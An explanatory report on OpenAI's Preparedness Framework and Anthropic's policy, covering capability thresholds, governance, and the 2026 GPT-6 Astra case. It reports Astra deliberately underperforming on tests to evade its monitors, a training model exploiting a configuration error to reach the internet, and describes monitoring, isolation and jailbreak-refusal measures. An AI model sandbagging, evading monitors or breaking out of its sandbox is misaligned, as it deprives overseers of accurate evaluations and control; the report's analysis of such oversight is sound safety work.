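OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the dangerous ability. The 80% mark on the biological-risk test that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed appears to be one of these. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

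The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include laboratory studies, consultations with experts, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. If the automated scores stay below their set levels, the group may place the model below the threshold without a deep dive.

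For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could lead to severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

The group only advises, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

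Mowshowitz objects that this leaves the whole decision to the chief executive. He wanted the testing team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto. That would sometimes delay a harmless model, but under the present rules the chief executive, who feels the most commercial pressure to release a model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It said only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations.

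### What a test can rule out

OpenAI acknowledges in its 2026 legal document that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Such tests measure something a dangerous model would need, such as knowledge of virology, which a much less dangerous model may also have. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 100 models could help a novice make a known weapon, and that all 10 would pass a written test. If 30 of the other 90 would also pass, any model that fails lacks the ability, but only a quarter of those that pass have it.

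Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the model did its best. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. The 2025 framework calls this "sandbagging" and suggests either finding a way to overcome it or assuming a high score to be cautious.

If a model passes the tests and further study doesn't settle whether it has crossed the threshold, the developer has to choose which mistake to risk. An unnecessary High rating costs money and leads the model to refuse some legitimate researchers, while failing to give a needed one could let many people get dangerous help before anybody notices. OpenAI says it has therefore treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, as it did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in biology.

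OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so two committees could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The framework commits the company to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross one.

Precaution is also more burdensome at Critical, where applying the rule strictly would mean stopping development because of a doubt. A developer therefore has a stronger incentive to wait for proof at the level where a mistake would be worse. Anthropic's record fits this pattern, since it acted while still uncertain at its lower threshold but has not done so at CB-2.

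### The duties at each level

When OpenAI switched from risk levels to capability levels in April 2025, its duties also changed. In the table, the 2023 columns refer to a model's score after safeguards, and the later columns refer to what the model can do.

| Level | 2023: release | 2023: further development | Since April 2025: release | Since April 2025: further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
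| Medium or below | Allowed | Allowed | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| High | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed with sufficient safeguards | Allowed with High-standard security |
| Critical | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with sufficient safeguards | Halted until OpenAI has specified Critical standards, then allowed with sufficient safeguards |

The last row shows the largest change. OpenAI can now continue to develop a Critical model, and even release it, if the company judges the safeguards sufficient. Mowshowitz calls the new approach a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments. He concedes that it changes little in practice for High models, because OpenAI was always going to rely on safeguards at that level, but he knows of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical models.

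The halt ends once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself and doesn't need outside approval for it. The framework also requires OpenAI to have the safeguards in place while it develops the model. For biology, the Critical threshold also requires OpenAI to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

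For a model at the High threshold, the framework allows OpenAI to argue in three ways that people will not be able to misuse it. OpenAI can show that the model reliably withholds dangerous help, that monitoring will catch people who try to misuse it before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can combine these arguments, but they must address every plausible route to severe harm.

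The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard extremely vague because it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a requirement that could apply at any level of capability. The framework's appendix lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI calls them illustrative. It does not specify what rate of successful misuse would be too high.

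### Why the Critical duties begin before release

A model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it takes harmful actions itself. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to the public product, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

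At High, OpenAI requires security against theft during development but requires safeguards against misuse only at release. When Anthropic narrowed its own security standard in May 2025, it gave a reason for treating early theft as less important at this level. At its lower threshold, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect this risk.

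That reasoning fails at Critical, where one expert team with one stolen copy of the model could be enough, as could an employee with the right training or a model that can complete the work through laboratory equipment. OpenAI says its approach to Critical models must hold up against malicious people inside and outside the company and against misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

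A High model needs strong security too, because a thief could publish its weights and give any novice a copy without safeguards. For the same reason, the security has to be in place before the release date.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
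|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters, controls on trusted users' access, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or through stolen weights |
| CB-2 | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |

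SL4 is the fourth of five security levels that RAND has defined for protecting model weights. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendation at CB-1. It states no similar expectation for CB-2, where its plan does not include a halt.

Anthropic's reason is that the total danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. This is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what competitors do. It is a weaker argument against protecting weights to a higher standard, since a theft from Anthropic would add to the danger even if other companies were careless.

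The policy includes two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument but Anthropic cannot yet. But "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would trigger neither promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

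### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rule

OpenAI has publicly applied its Critical rule only once, to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. This overlapped with its response to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
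| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra tasks were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
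| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the first announcement rested on preliminary tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. By September, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate trials led by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

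OpenAI wrote new requirements for developing Astra while it collected this evidence. It isolated risky work so that a single compromised component would not give a model access to the internet. It also began to monitor everything Astra did with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model and required Astra models to pass an alignment test before employees could use them widely.

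To prepare Astra for release, OpenAI trained it to refuse more harmful requests. In a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The company warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

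OpenAI acted on a suspicion more than three weeks before it declared the crossing, which is close to the early stop that Mowshowitz had wanted. But it never announced a complete halt, and some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls while OpenAI was still working out the requirements. If Astra was already Critical on 7 August, a strict reading of OpenAI's framework would have required OpenAI to stop that work too.

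By the time OpenAI formally declared the crossing, it had already written its requirements and restarted the large run, so the declaration did not stop anything. OpenAI released the model two days later. It published the requirements in blog posts and the system card instead of a revised framework, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which of them a future Critical model must meet.

OpenAI has given the length of two pauses, and both followed security failures. The two-week pause came after the Hugging Face break-in. The second came after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Astra had already met the company's standard for release by then. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI can tell in advance which safeguards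 are sufficient, though it doesn't show that the standard was wrong for Astra.

### What carries over to biology

The Astra case shows how OpenAI would probably handle a suspected Critical model in biology. OpenAI would restrict work on the model before it was certain the model was Critical, write requirements as it went along, and consider releasing it with limited access for the most dangerous uses. Encrypting the weights, monitoring, and restricting employees' access would also be useful for a biological model.

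The evidence would be much harder to get in biology. OpenAI could let Astra attack real software in a closed environment and see whether the attack worked, but there is no safe equivalent for a new biological weapon. The doubt about Astra lasted less than four weeks, whereas doubt about a biological capability might never end, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to keep a burdensome precaution in force indefinitely.

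Isolation would also achieve less for the expert clause. Cutting a model off from the internet can stop it from attacking computers, and cutting it off from laboratory equipment would stop it from carrying out the work described in the full-cycle clause. But neither measure prevents an employee from reading a dangerous answer and acting on it elsewhere, so controlling who may ask which questions matters more for the expert clause.

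Limited release is also harder to justify for a biological model. Software companies can use a model like Astra to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI reported the two it had found to the software's maintainers. A biological model could help vaccine researchers, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than most software repairs.

OpenAI has published no equivalent set of requirements for a Critical model in biology. If a model reaches that level before it does, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development. The standards it wrote for Astra would address only part of the problem.

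### If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also

- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly; and
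- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this claim.

OpenAI argues in its defence that a rival's release could raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can download an unprotected model that helps novices make known weapons, refusing the same help in ChatGPT protects fewer people and still inconveniences researchers. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

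Mowshowitz thinks the public acknowledgement gives companies a good incentive, because OpenAI would have to draw attention to a competitor's recklessness and admit to lowering its own standards. But he wants the acknowledgement to name the competitor and explain what it did. He also worries that two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, and suggests that a trusted third party compare them. He worries most that a company could easily use the clause as an excuse, especially if the rival's model is much less capable than its own.

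The conditions are weaker than they look. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. The test of overall risk has the same problem as comparing each model with the previous one, because every company can find that relaxing its own safeguards slightly adds little to the danger others have already created. If ten companies each added 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack (an invented figure), each might decide that its own share wasn't meaningful, but together they would add one percentage point.

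OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, although it has no clause identical to OpenAI's. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed while the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must discuss its competitors' models and safeguards in its published risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. OpenAI's clause requires no such approval, although OpenAI's board could reverse an adjustment.

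OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released Astra. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported that the company was calling for shared safety standards, under which a developer would have to show adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI argued that such standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, and said it had paused its own training at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable rules. If every developer met the same standard, OpenAI would rarely have grounds to use the clause. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standard.
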